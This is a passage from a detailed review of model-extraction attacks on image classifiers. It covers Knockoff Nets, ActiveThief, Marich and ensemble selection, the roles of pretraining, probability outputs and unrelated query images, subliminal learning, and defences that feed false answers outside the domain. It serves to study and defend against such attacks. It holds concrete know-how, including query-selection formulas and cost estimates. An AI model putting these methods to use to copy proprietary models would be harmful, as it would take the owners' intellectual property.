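With ImageNet and OpenImages, the gains were smaller, at most 4.5 points. With OpenImages, the bird copy reached 57% accuracy using about two thirds as many queries as random drawing needed. The categories that the program came to draw from most make sense for two of the victims. For birds, the leading ImageNet classes were goldfinch, house finch and junco. For indoor scenes, they included library, pool table, crib and altar. Several of these are objects found in a particular kind of room, which again shows how much related material the class overlap misses.

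For eye disease, the leading classes were carbonara, manhole cover and electric fan. The victim gave confident answers to every kind of picture, so the certainty reward carried almost no information. Orekondy and colleagues write that the strategy improved performance for all victims, but their table shows that the eye-disease copy got worse with two of the three collections. The largest drop, from 47.7% to 44.6% with ImageNet, lowers the chance-corrected ratio from 0.73 to 0.65. That drop amounts to 31 of 1,000 test scans, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs, so part of it could be noise.

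The researchers also tried rewarding uncertainty, a common way to choose examples for human annotators. In the mixed pool it did worse than the other rewards, since the pictures that gave uncertain predictions were mostly irrelevant to the victim's task. Without the tree, the program needed twice as many queries to bring the bird copy to 50% accuracy.

### How much did shared pretraining contribute?

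The victim and the copy started from the same ImageNet weights, and many of the queries were also ImageNet pictures. The copy therefore began with the same features the victim was built on.

In a supplement, Orekondy and colleagues copied smaller victims that had no pretraining. A copy of a handwritten-digit classifier, also without pretraining, reached 0.98 of the victim's accuracy whether the queries showed letters, Japanese characters or items of clothing. On CIFAR-10, which was much harder, a copy without pretraining reached 46.5% after 50,000 queries, while one pretrained on a different task reached 78.9%. Stealing a model without pretraining the copy is thus possible, but the copy can be much less accurate on tasks harder than simple digits.

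*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* changes the victim instead. The copies were still pretrained, but when a small victim network trained from scratch replaced the pretrained one, their relative accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.60 for traffic signs and from 0.93 to 0.73 for CIFAR-10. The authors conclude that the attack works less well if the victim does not build on a pretrained model. But the new victims also had far fewer layers and a different training procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The group's earlier poster reports the opposite result for CIFAR-10, with 0.81 for a small network and 0.77 for the pretrained one.

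In a later study, *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) sent 5,000 random ImageNet pictures to victims built on different pretrained models and received only top-1 labels. Some victims used ResNets, and others used vision transformers, a newer design, pretrained on a 14-million-image version of ImageNet. The copy was a large vision transformer. Raj and Varma trained only the final layer of both victim and copy on the new task.

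In the indoor task, agreement between victim and copy rose from 40.2% for the smallest ResNet victim to 60.5% for the large transformer. It rose from 46.2% to 62.9% for objects and from 73.2% to 94.3% for CIFAR-10. Raj and Varma suggest that when the victim and the copy start from the same strong features, the attacker only has to recover the simple final layer. But the transformer victims were also more accurate, which by itself makes high agreement easier.

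The quality of the attacker's pretrained model seems to matter at least as much as its similarity to the victim's. Against one transformer victim in the indoor task, a ResNet copy reached 25.4% agreement and the large transformer reached 46.8%, so the copy's starting model made a large difference. Against the smallest ResNet victim in the object task, a copy with the same design and pretrained weights reached only 25.3%, while the large transformer reached 46.2%, so an exact match was not necessary.

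The advantage also shrank when the victim's owner had retrained every layer. For CIFAR-10, agreement was then 93–94% for three ResNet victims and 91–94% for two transformers.

Orekondy and colleagues found that copies with more capable architectures performed better, whether the victim was a ResNet-34 or a VGG-16. AlexNet, an older design, performed worst, and the largest networks performed best.

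### What if the victim returns less information?

Orekondy and colleagues tested on the object victim whether a provider can make copying harder by shortening its answers. The copy kept 99% of the accuracy of one trained on full probability vectors when the victim rounded its probabilities to two decimals, 96% when it returned only the five highest, and 91% when it returned only the two highest. With only a top-1 label, the copy kept 76% to 84%, depending on the query budget. The researchers concluded that shorter answers have a minimal effect, which is fair for rounding but not for top-1 labels.

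The reproduction found larger losses:

| Victim | Classes | Copy, full vectors | Copy, top-1 labels | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% | 61% |
| Birds | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% | 33% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 75% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 92% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more information when there are 200 alternatives. That explanation fits the results for birds and objects but not for CIFAR-10, where the copy lost 17.5 points with only ten classes, although Atli and colleagues describe that loss as low.

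The figures for full vectors also differ from those in the main reproduction, where the bird copy reached 70.9% and the CIFAR-10 copy 88.2%, even though the victims' accuracies are the same in both. Results for this attack vary a good deal with details of the set-up, so only comparisons within the table are safe.

Later experiments confirm that a bird-species classifier is hard to copy from labels alone. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024), which proposes a rival attack, reports that Knockoff Nets reached 19.3% accuracy on this task with 10,000 queries and 25.9% with 20,000. Other researchers have designed attacks specifically for top-1 labels. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), for example, tests one on the same bird and object tasks with 30,000 queries.

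### The face-analysis service

Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that estimates characteristics of faces. Their queries cost about $30, enough for 15,000 to 30,000 answers at the going rate of $1 to $2 per thousand.

We can learn little about unrelated images from this result, because all the queries showed faces. The service returned nothing for a picture without a face, so random photographs would have wasted money. The researchers used two sources, 220,000 pictures of celebrities and 98,000 faces they cropped from OpenImages. Unlike in the other experiments, they knew what the classes meant.

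Orekondy and colleagues had no access to the service's test data either, so they made two test sets of about 5,000 images, using the service's answers as labels after checking them by hand. The copies reached 0.76 to 0.82 of the service's accuracy. The copy trained on OpenImages faces did better, reaching 0.82 on both test sets, even though there were fewer than half as many of these faces to draw from. The researchers attribute this to the faces' greater variety. A larger network made little difference here.

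### Fewer queries and the value of in-domain data

The main Knockoff results depend on many queries. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* tests the attack with fewer, using full probability vectors. The object copy reached 49.3% with 10,000 queries and 53.1% with 20,000, compared with 75.4% with 60,000 in the original experiment. The eye-disease copy reached 29.3% and 38.2%, where guessing on a balanced test set would score 20%. These smaller-query results deserve some caution because they are baselines in a paper proposing a competing method, whose authors had less reason to tune the older attack.

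In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that in-domain data matters most in such attacks. They gave the attacker part of a CIFAR-10 victim's training set and used other images for the rest of the query budget, which was 50,000 in most tests. The additional queries improved the copy's performance by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% when it had half. Without the additional queries, a copy trained on a tenth of the training images reached 79.2% accuracy and one trained on half reached 92.1%, compared with the victim's 95.5%.

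This seems to conflict with the bird result from the mixed pool, where other images added 4.4 points even though the attacker had the whole training set. The size of the training sets probably explains the difference. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and the bird task has about 30, so the bird copy had much more left to learn. The two results suggest that unrelated images are most useful when related ones are scarce.

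Medical images are often scarce, and the eye-disease results suggest that photographs of everyday things are a weak substitute. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) reject ImageNet as too dissimilar for attacking medical models, without testing it. They queried a gallbladder cancer classifier with 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos and received top-1 labels. With random selection, as in Knockoff Nets, copies of four designs reached 62.3% to 71.3% accuracy, against the victim's 90.2%, so related images did not make up for the small query budget and label-only answers.

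## Why can unrelated images teach a task they do not show, and when do they stop working?

There are four main explanations for why a photograph of a teapot can help to copy a bird classifier. The classifier uses the same parameters for teapots and birds, so its output for the teapot may carry information about how it classifies birds. A full probability vector also scores the teapot against all 200 species at once. The copy may already have most of the features it needs from pretraining. Finally, a varied collection of images leads the classifier to predict more of its classes.

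### One set of parameters for every input

Shafran and colleagues illustrate shared parameters with a small classifier. Its inputs are points (x, y) with x between 0 and 100, and the line y = αx, with α = 1, separates its two classes. Only inputs with x between 20 and 80 matter for the task, but the attacker does not know this range.

Copying the classifier means finding α. Suppose the attacker queries the points (50, 40) and (50, 60). The first lies below the line and the second above it, so α must be between 0.8 and 1.2. The points (10, 8) and (10, 12) lie outside the domain, but they give exactly the same bounds. Shafran and colleagues count two queries as enough for this classifier, wherever they fall. (The count is schematic, since two class labels only narrow α to a range.)

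They then add an unrelated boundary line to each of the outer regions, from 0 to 20 and from 80 to 100. Each new line has its own slope and intercept, so there are now 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 parameters, and the attacker needs at least 6 queries. With two such lines in each outer region, there are 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 parameters, and the attacker needs at least 10 queries. The boundary inside the domain is the same in all three cases. An attacker who knew where the domain was could still copy that boundary with two queries, so the extra queries are needed only because the attacker doesn't know which answers matter.

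Unrelated queries therefore work better the more closely the victim's behaviour outside its domain is related to its behaviour inside it. We can't infer from the example how close that relationship is in a real neural network, which has millions of parameters and can behave quite differently in different parts of its input space.

### Learning 1,000 classes from one photograph

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, tested how much a network can learn from another network's outputs on crops of a single picture. They cut the picture into many small crops, rotated, skewed and recoloured them, and during training pasted parts of some crops into others. They trained a student network, starting from random weights, to match a teacher's probabilities for these images. This is ordinary distillation, but it uses only the teacher's outputs, so an attacker could in principle do the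 same.

On CIFAR-10, the student reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for a student trained on the teacher's answers to all 50,000 original training images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the two students reached 73.8% and 78.1%. Asano and Saeed also copied an ImageNet classifier using crops of a busy city scene, which contains almost none of the 1,000 classes. The teacher's accuracy was 69.5%, while a student of the same design reached 66.2% and a larger one reached 69.0%.

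This is strong evidence that a network's outputs on unrelated images can reveal how it classifies related ones, because the student had no pretrained features and trained on hardly any examples of the classes. In a plot of the CIFAR-10 student's internal representations, the crops lay together in the centre and the real test images were spread around the outside, so the student was applying what it had learned to images quite unlike those it had trained on.

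The choice of picture mattered a great deal, especially when there were many classes:

| Source picture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.3% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Hubble telescope image | 88.2% | 39.7% | not reported |
| Bridge | 92.2% | 57.9% | 34.8% |
| City scene | 93.1% | 64.9% | 47.0% |
| Animals | 93.3% | 66.1% | not reported |

Detailed pictures worked best. Across 23 further images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 tended to rise with the size of the compressed image file, a rough measure of detail. The ImageNet student trained on noise scored 0.1%, no better than blind guessing among 1,000 classes.

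Asano and Saeed found that crops of 1,000 different ImageNet pictures worked better than crops of the city scene when both students had the same teacher, with 50.9% accuracy on ImageNet against 45.6%. They also report 56.8% for the city crops after 50 passes, but that student had a different teacher, so the higher figure does not count against the value of variety.

Using a single photograph can still require many queries. The teacher had to answer again whenever the training program altered or mixed the crops, and the comparison of source pictures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 ran for 1,000 passes. These answers cost the teacher's owner little, but an attacker would have to pay for them.

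### What a probability vector adds

A victim model that classifies bird species has no correct label for a photo of a teapot. If it returns only the top-1 label "house sparrow", the attacker learns only that the teapot falls somewhere in the large region that the victim assigns to house sparrows. A probability vector also gives the teapot's position relative to every other species, so a single unrelated image can help the copy place many boundaries.

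Asano and Saeed measured how accuracy changed when the teacher's answers contained less information. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 93.3% with full vectors to 93.0% with the five highest probabilities and 91.9% with top-1 labels. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 68.7% to 64.7% and 60.8%, respectively. The loss was largest on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 69.0% with full vectors to 43.8% with top-1 labels.

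The distance between the queries and the victim's domain also matters. Shafran and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer in their CIFAR-10 tests, filling the rest of the query budget with other images.

| Share of the training set | Other queries | Copy, top-1 labels | Copy, probability vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random pixels | 26.4% | 47.2% |
| 1% | Photographs of house numbers | 68.1% | 75.3% |
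| 10% | Random pixels | 81.3% | 82.6% |

Probability vectors make unrelated queries more informative. They added 21 points when nearly all the queries were random pixels, but only 7 when the queries were real photographs and about 1 when the attacker had a tenth of the training set. They are not essential, however. The Copycat study copied its victim models from top-1 labels alone, though it used about three million images.

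### Are pretrained features necessary?

In the single-photograph experiment, a network learned from unrelated images without the pretrained features that the Knockoff copies had. *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (Frank and Davis, 2024) confirms this result for a wider range of tasks and images.

Frank and Davis trained teachers on six tasks and distilled each into students with random starting weights, using up to 50,000 images from various sources. The images were ordinary photographs, abstract patterns drawn by small graphics programs called shaders, scattered shapes in plain colours, or random noise. When they had to reduce the size of a source, they sorted its images by the class the teacher gave them and drew a set number from each class. The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet-18 students. The ImageNet column excludes classes that overlap with the teacher's.

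| Teacher's task | Classes | Teacher | Teacher's own training images | ImageNet, other classes | Food photographs | Shader patterns | Plain shapes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 69.2% |
| Satellite images of land | 10 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 54.6% |
| Pet breeds | 37 | 91.4% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% | 42.2% | 3.4% |
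| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 77.5% | 78.4% | 76.7% | 71.5% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 22.1% |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 91.3% | 89.6% | 83.9% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 40.7% | 1.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 65.7% | 67.1% | 59.4% | 40.1% | 56.9% | 28.0% | 5.4% |

Frank and Davis's CIFAR-10 student reached 94.7% with ImageNet photographs from other classes, while Orekondy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 copy without pretraining reached only 46.5% after 50,000 queries. The number of answers probably explains much of this difference. Frank and Davis distorted and blended their images during 400 passes and had the teacher answer the altered versions, so 50,000 images could produce up to 20 million different queries. If the number of answers does explain the difference, pretrained features mainly let an attacker reach with tens of thousands of queries what might otherwise take millions.

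### Noise and shared starting weights

In a 2025 paper, Cloud and colleagues use the term "subliminal learning" for a student model picking up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. Their experiment on handwritten digits shows how much a student can learn this way when it starts from the same weights as its teacher.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) summarises an experiment with a small teacher network that had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher on digits used only the ten digit outputs, but it also changed the three extra outputs because they depend on the same inner layers. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and trained on images of random noise to match only the three extra outputs. It recognised more than half of the test digits, although during training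 it saw neither a digit nor any of the teacher's answers about digits.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times, each time with new random weights and 60,000 noise images. The students' accuracy averaged 55.3% but ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the student reached 75.2% accuracy when it started with the same weights as its teacher, but 9.5%, no better than guessing, when it started with different weights.

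The effect depends on changes to the inner layers. Accuracy reached 73.1% when Li and colleagues trained only the inner layers, but stayed at 8.4% when they trained only the extra outputs.

Li and colleagues also worked out why shared weights make the difference. They consider one small training step by the teacher on a digit, followed by one small step by the student on a noise image. The student's scores for that digit then change by approximately

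Δz ≈ η η_T M Mᵀ (−∇ℓ)

Here η and η_T are the step sizes of the student and the teacher, and moving the scores in the direction −∇ℓ reduces the teacher's error on the digit. The matrix M describes how an adjustment made through the extra outputs on the noise image affects the digit scores. For any vector v, vᵀM Mᵀv equals the squared length of Mᵀv, so it can't be negative. To a first approximation, the student's step therefore moves the scores towards the correct answer or has no effect on the error. This guarantee no longer holds if the two networks start from different weights, because the two matrices in the product no longer match.

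The guarantee covers only one training step, but real training takes many, so Kitkana and Arora measured throughout the student's training whether the updates that matched the extra outputs also pointed towards better digit recognition. The updates did on 78% of the steps, but only very slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). When they removed this helpful component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student still learned to match the extra outputs just as well. The digit recognition therefore came from a weak but persistent bias in the updates.

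Unlike this student, an attacker receives the victim's actual class probabilities but doesn't normally know its starting weights. Frank and Davis's CIFAR-10 students learned from noise with new random weights, even when the student was a Wide ResNet and the teacher an ordinary ResNet, so copying doesn't require the victim's starting weights. The nearest parallel to the digit experiment in model extraction is a victim and a copy that both start from the same public ImageNet weights, as in Knockoff Nets. The digit experiment makes it plausible that a shared start helps the attacker, but it doesn't measure how much.

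Noise does not always make good queries. Li and colleagues found that their student learned more from noise than from real digits, and they suggest that noise reaches more of the network's inner features. But Frank and Davis's ResNet-18 students, which did not share the teacher's weights, learned less from noise than from any other source on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, CIFAR-10, only photographs of aircraft and pets did worse.

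### Variety, class coverage and missing patterns

The random-pixel queries in the Copycat study failed because a copy needs examples of every class it is meant to learn. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) tests this directly, using about 10,000 images of house numbers and everyday objects unrelated to the teacher's task. The number of classes the teacher assigned to these images varied from two to ten, and the student's accuracy rose steadily as the number of classes increased. The gain cannot have come from extra images, because the number of images stayed the same.

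Narrow image collections make poor queries even when they show some of the victim's classes. In Frank and Davis's experiments, a CIFAR-10 student trained on aircraft photographs reached 11.4% accuracy, although aeroplanes are one of the ten classes. Pictures of pets gave 30.9%, although cats and dogs are two of the classes. Satellite images of land, which show none of the ten classes clearly, gave 89.1%. Some of the difference may come from dataset size, since the pet collection has only about 3,600 images. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reports a similar pattern, in which a large set of near-identical retinal scans made poor queries for every other victim.

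Covering the teacher's classes is not enough, however. Frank and Davis balanced the noise images across the classes as far as they could, but the aircraft student still scored 1.1% and the pet student 3.4%, close to chance. These students may have failed because, as *Mosaicking to Distill* (2021) suggests, images too different from the victim's domain can lack patterns that matter for the task, so the student cannot learn how the teacher uses them.

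This also fits the results for real and abstract images. Plain coloured shapes were enough to teach the satellite task, probably because colour and simple texture largely distinguish forest from water or farmland. They reached only about 41% on aircraft models and 42% on pet breeds, which differ in small details. Asano and Saeed found a milder version of this problem when they trained a student on crops of one picture. Of the five larger datasets on which they tested this, the student fell furthest behind its teacher on 102 types of flower, scoring 83.8% against 87.9%.

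### Victims with misleading answers outside their domain

To test how much attackers depend on informative answers to unrelated images, Shafran and colleagues altered real classifiers. Like the line with extra boundaries, the altered classifiers behaved normally inside their domain but followed unrelated rules elsewhere.

The altered victim first checks how confident the original model is about a query, using probabilities softened with a temperature of 2. If the confidence is above a threshold, it returns the original model's answer. Otherwise it returns a false one, which it produces in three steps:

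1. It compares the image's features with a set of reference points, five for each class, and finds the nearest one.
2. It looks up a different class that the researchers have assigned to that reference point.
3. It draws a realistic set of scores for that class from a statistical model of the original victim's outputs.

Similar images tend to get similar false answers, and the attacker cannot easily tell these false answers from real ones. The thresholds ranged from 75% to 99%, and higher thresholds led to more false answers.

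On CIFAR-10, the attacker had between none and half of the victim's training images, and added either 50,000 photographs of house numbers or 20 million synthetic images made with the method of Truong and colleagues. Attackers who used synthetic images had at most 30% of the training set. Against the unaltered victim, both kinds of query helped attackers who had few in-domain images. Against the altered victims, most of this benefit disappeared, and the copies' accuracy fell towards the level reached with in-domain images alone, sometimes below it. The false answers reduced accuracy more when the attacker had fewer in-domain images.

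These results support the idea that unrelated queries work because a victim's answers outside its domain are connected to its answers inside it. When the researchers altered the victim to remove that connection, the queries lost most of their usefulness. But the researchers designed the alteration to produce this effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about how ordinary victims behave.

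The altered victims also gave false answers to some genuine images, because a confidence threshold is a crude way to detect unrelated ones. Without the extra softening, the original victim was more than 90% confident about 59% of random-pixel images. The softening reduced this share to 0.00001%, but it also made the model less confident in general. Shafran and colleagues report that most queries from legitimate users are unaffected. They present the altered victims as a way to study attacks rather than a finished defence, and they expect that a better detector would separate the two kinds of image more cleanly.

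### Is the victim only a labelling service?

From these and other tests, Shafran and colleagues conclude that the success of an attack depends mostly on in-domain data. Without such data, an attacker needs an enormous number of queries, as the 20 million synthetic images suggest. An attacker with enough in-domain data gains little from the victim except labels, which human annotators could also provide.

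To support the second half of this argument, they trained copies on the same in-domain images with three kinds of label: the victim's probability vectors, its top-1 labels and the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the results were nearly the same. The three copies also learned at about the same speed with 30% of the training set, but probability vectors gave some advantage when the attacker had only 5%. The authors add that annotators may be cheaper than the victim for many tasks, though probably not for medical images.

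None of this depends on the altered victims, and it is convincing for CIFAR-10, but it may not hold for every task. In the Copycat study, an object classifier trained on the victim's labels was more accurate than one trained on the correct labels, although the choice of test images probably explains part of the gain.

The broader claim about in-domain data is weaker when the victim is unaltered. The CIFAR-10 copy reached 75.3% with 500 training images and 49,500 photographs of house numbers, close to the 79.2% it reached with 5,000 training images alone. About eleven photographs of house numbers thus nearly made up for each missing in-domain image. Even adding images of random pixels to the 5,000 training images helped a little, raising the copy to 82.6%.

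Shafran and colleagues partly acknowledge this. In the 2023 version of their paper, they note that an attacker with few in-domain images did extract the unaltered CIFAR-10 victim by adding either the synthetic images or photographs from CIFAR-100, which has classes similar to some in CIFAR-10. In the 2024 version, they call out-of-domain queries "a feasible substitute" in such cases, as long as the victim's answers to them are informative.

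They also tested ImageNet queries on the object, bird and indoor victims from Knockoff Nets. In the original Knockoff experiments, copies of these three reached at least 0.89 times the victims' accuracy with only 60,000 ImageNet images. The copies benefited from pretraining and full probability vectors, but the victims were ordinary classifiers and the attack used far fewer than 20 million queries.

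The comparison with a labelling service also does not hold for unrelated images. An annotator can identify a sparrow, but a teapot has no correct bird species. The attacker can get a label for the teapot only from the victim model, and that label is useful because it helps show where the victim's decision boundaries lie.

Whether in-domain data is the better choice depends on the task. Anyone can collect and label thousands of suitable pictures for CIFAR-10, so an attacker has little reason to rely on unrelated ones. An attacker has more reason to try substitutes for medical images, although everyday photographs worked poorly against the eye-disease victim model.

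## Which images from a large collection are worth sending?

An attacker can download millions of unrelated photographs but may be able to send only a few thousand of them to the victim model. Choosing which ones to send is a form of active learning, which researchers developed to reduce human labelling. A program trains a model on a few labelled examples, uses that model to find the unlabelled examples that should improve it most, and sends only those to a person for labelling. In model extraction, the victim model supplies the labels instead of a person.

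ActiveThief, an attack by Pal and colleagues, chooses individual images according to how the partly trained copy classifies them. Unlike the adaptive strategy in Knockoff Nets, it needs no category labels.

### How ActiveThief chooses images

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends a random set of images, called the seed, to the victim.
2. The attacker trains a copy from scratch on all the answers collected so far.
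3. The copy predicts a probability vector for every image that the attacker has not yet sent.
4. A selection strategy uses these predictions to choose the next batch, which the attacker sends to the victim before returning to step 2.

The predictions in step 3 use none of the query budget, because the attacker runs the copy. They are full probability vectors even if the victim returns only top-1 labels. Pal and colleagues usually ran ten rounds. They used a tenth of the budget on the seed and a fifth on images for checking the copy's progress, so a budget of 30,000 left 21,000 images to select, or 2,100 per round.

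They compared random selection with four strategies. Uncertainty selection takes the images whose predictions have the highest entropy:

H = − Σ_j q_j log q_j

Here q_j is the probability the copy assigns to class j. With three bird species, a prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11, while three equal probabilities give the maximum, 1.10.

K-center selection looks for variety. It repeatedly picks the image whose prediction is least like those of the images already chosen:

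next image = argmax_x min_c ‖q(x) − q(c)‖²

Here x ranges over the unsent images and c over the chosen ones. The distance is between the copy's predictions for the two images, so a teapot and a lorry count as near-duplicates if the copy gives them the same probabilities.

The DFAL strategy selects images close to the copy's decision boundary. For each image, the DeepFool algorithm finds a small alteration that changes the label the copy gives it. DFAL chooses the images that need the smallest alterations, and the attacker sends the unaltered originals.

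Images near the boundary may be informative but very similar to each other, while the varied images K-center picks may be uninformative. Pal and colleagues therefore combined the two strategies. They shortlist the images closest to the boundary, as many as the total query budget allows, and use K-center to pick each batch from that shortlist.

### Selection against volume

In the image experiments, the victim returned top-1 labels, and the copy had the same small convolutional design. The thief dataset was 120,000 ImageNet pictures, reduced in size and without their labels. The table shows the copy's agreement with the victim for random selection and the combined strategy.

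| Task | Random, 10,000 | Combined, 10,000 | Random, 20,000 | Combined, 20,000 | Random, 30,000 | Combined, 30,000 | All 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91.64% | 95.40% | 95.90% | 97.65% | 97.36% | 98.18% | 98.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.75% | 61.52% | 71.38% | 73.47% | 76.82% | 78.36% | 84.99% |
| Traffic signs | 67.72% | 70.79% | 79.49% | 84.29% | 83.84% | 86.71% | 93.68% |

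Except on the digits, sending more images helped more than choosing them well. At 30,000 queries, selection added 1.5 points for CIFAR-10 and 2.9 for traffic signs. Sending the whole collection added another 6.6 and 7.0 points. Pal and colleagues call the agreement from the selected images comparable to that from the full set, which is true only for the digits.

Selecting images saved queries. For digits, 15,000 selected images gave a better copy than 30,000 random ones, and for traffic signs, 20,000 selected images were enough to beat 30,000 random ones. For CIFAR-10, using 30,000 selected images instead of 30,000 random ones improved the copy about as much as the last 5,000 random queries had. At the $1 per thousand queries that Microsoft charged for its emotion API, these savings come to between $5 and $15, and the attacker has to train the copy about ten extra times to get them. Selection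 therefore makes most sense when the provider limits the number of queries or charges far more per query.

The gains were fairly consistent across the three tasks and five budgets. K-center beat random selection in 14 of the 15 comparisons and the combined strategy did so in 13, but uncertainty selection did so in only nine. The individual gaps are less reliable because the results don't include the spread over repeated runs, and agreement sometimes fell as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10, for example, DFAL's agreement fell from 77.41% to 77.00% between 25,000 and 30,000 queries.

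Receiving probability vectors from the victim instead of top-1 labels made a larger difference than the choice of images. With 10,000 queries and the best strategy for each task, probability vectors raised agreement from 64.20% to 77.29% for CIFAR-10, from 72.71% to 86.90% for traffic signs and from 95.80% to 98.61% for digits. All three results are better than those from 30,000 random images with top-1 labels.

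### More elaborate strategies

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) applies three filters in each round. The first keeps the images about which the copy is most uncertain. It runs first because it takes the least computation to apply to the whole collection. The second groups the remaining images by how the entropy of the copy's prediction would change if the image changed slightly, and keeps a varied subset. The third finds the images already sent on which the copy's prediction differs most from the victim's label, and keeps the new images closest to them.

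The filters are meant to maximise a single quantity:

F = (entropy of the copy's predictions) − (average loss between the victim's answers and the copy's)

Karmakar and Basu prove that raising F brings the copy's distribution of answers closer to the victim's and increases the information the copy holds about the victim. When used to choose images, however, the loss term favours those on which the two models already agree, whereas Marich's last filter selects those on which they disagree. The filter therefore doesn't follow from the formula, though it is a sensible way to find what the copy still has to learn.

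Marich's hardest image test was against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.82% accuracy that returned only top-1 labels. With 8,429 ImageNet queries, Marich's copy reached 56.11%. The best of five simpler strategies, including random, uncertainty and K-center selection, reached 42.05% (the results table gives 40.66%). The lead was smaller for a digit classifier queried with 6,317 handwritten letters, at 86.83% against 82.51%.

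A 14-point lead is large, but the copy was still poor. Raj and Varma used a large pretrained transformer as the copy, and with 5,000 random images it reached 81% to 95% accuracy against their CIFAR-10 victims. An attacker with access to such a model would gain more from using it than from choosing images carefully.

Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Army of Thieves*, suspected that a single copy selects images poorly, particularly in the early rounds. They trained five pretrained networks of different designs on the same answers and tried two ways of selecting images with them. One averages the five probability vectors and takes the images whose average has the highest entropy. The other counts the networks' votes for each label, so an image scores zero if all five agree and highest if all five differ.

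They also tested two of ActiveThief's strategies with a single ResNet-34 as the copy. Each attack sent 30,000 images from the full ImageNet collection of 1.2 million and received top-1 labels. The table gives accuracy.

| Victim's task | One network, random | One network, uncertainty | One network, K-center | ResNet-34 from the ensemble, best result | Whole ensemble, averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
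| CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.0% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 48.6% |
| Objects | 59.0% | 54.1% | 58.8% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Birds | 33.8% | 29.4% | 34.6% | 36.3% | 38.8% |

Uncertainty selection did worse than random on every task, and K-center did better only for birds. This seriously challenges the ActiveThief results. One possible reason is that the collection was about ten times larger than the one Pal and colleagues used. The 2,700 most uncertain images out of 1.2 million are extreme cases, and many may fit none of the victim's classes. Jindal and colleagues likewise suggest that a single copy may select noisy images that harm its training.

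The ensemble beat random selection on all four tasks, but mostly because it had five networks. On CIFAR-10, its ResNet-34 member, trained on the images that the ensemble chose, did 1.4 points worse than a ResNet-34 trained on random images. On the other three tasks, it did between 0.4 and 2.5 points better. Another member, a more capable design called EfficientNet, reached 87.6% on CIFAR-10 by itself, well above the ensemble. The results include no ensemble trained on random images, which would have separated the effect of choosing the images from the effect of using five networks.

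The evidence that variety matters is clearer when a task has many similar classes. When Jindal and colleagues added K-center selection to the full version of their attack, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 68.2% for objects and from 39.3% to 45.9% for birds. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

AugSteal, a 2024 attack described in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), adds a filter based on heatmaps of the image regions that influence a classification. It also blends images to get more from each label.

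### Searching for the victim's domain

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*, look for whole categories that resemble the victim's training data, whereas the strategies so far judge images one at a time. They assume that an investigator has seized a model without knowing whether it classifies faces, traffic signs or something else, and that the model returns only top-1 labels.

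The method relies on ImageNet's hierarchy, a tree in which "airliner" and "warplane" sit on nearby branches under "aircraft". For each of the victim's classes, it looks for a group of categories with a high score:

score = α × (share of images that the victim assigns to the class) + (1 − α) × (average closeness of the categories in the tree)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The closeness of two categories is one divided by the length of the shortest path between them. The share includes rotated, shifted and otherwise altered versions of each image, because a classifier should recognise its own subject despite such changes.

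For the aeroplane class of a CIFAR-10 victim, the categories with the highest shares were airliner (0.94), wing (0.92), warplane (0.84) and hammerhead shark (0.74). The method drops hammerhead shark because it is far from the others in the tree. It keeps the best cluster of categories and discards any image in them that the victim doesn't label as an aeroplane.

Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of this victim, which had 94.9% accuracy, on 5,000 images from different sources:

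| Source of the 5,000 images | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random ImageNet pictures | 35.5% |
| Categories chosen by the victim's answers alone | 63.0% |
| Categories chosen by the victim's answers and the tree | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 training images that the victim had not used | 81.3% |

The tree helped most with trucks, raising the copy's accuracy on them from 38.7% to 79.8%. The victim labelled images from the "entertainment center" category as "truck" more often than images from any other category, probably because both objects are box-shaped.

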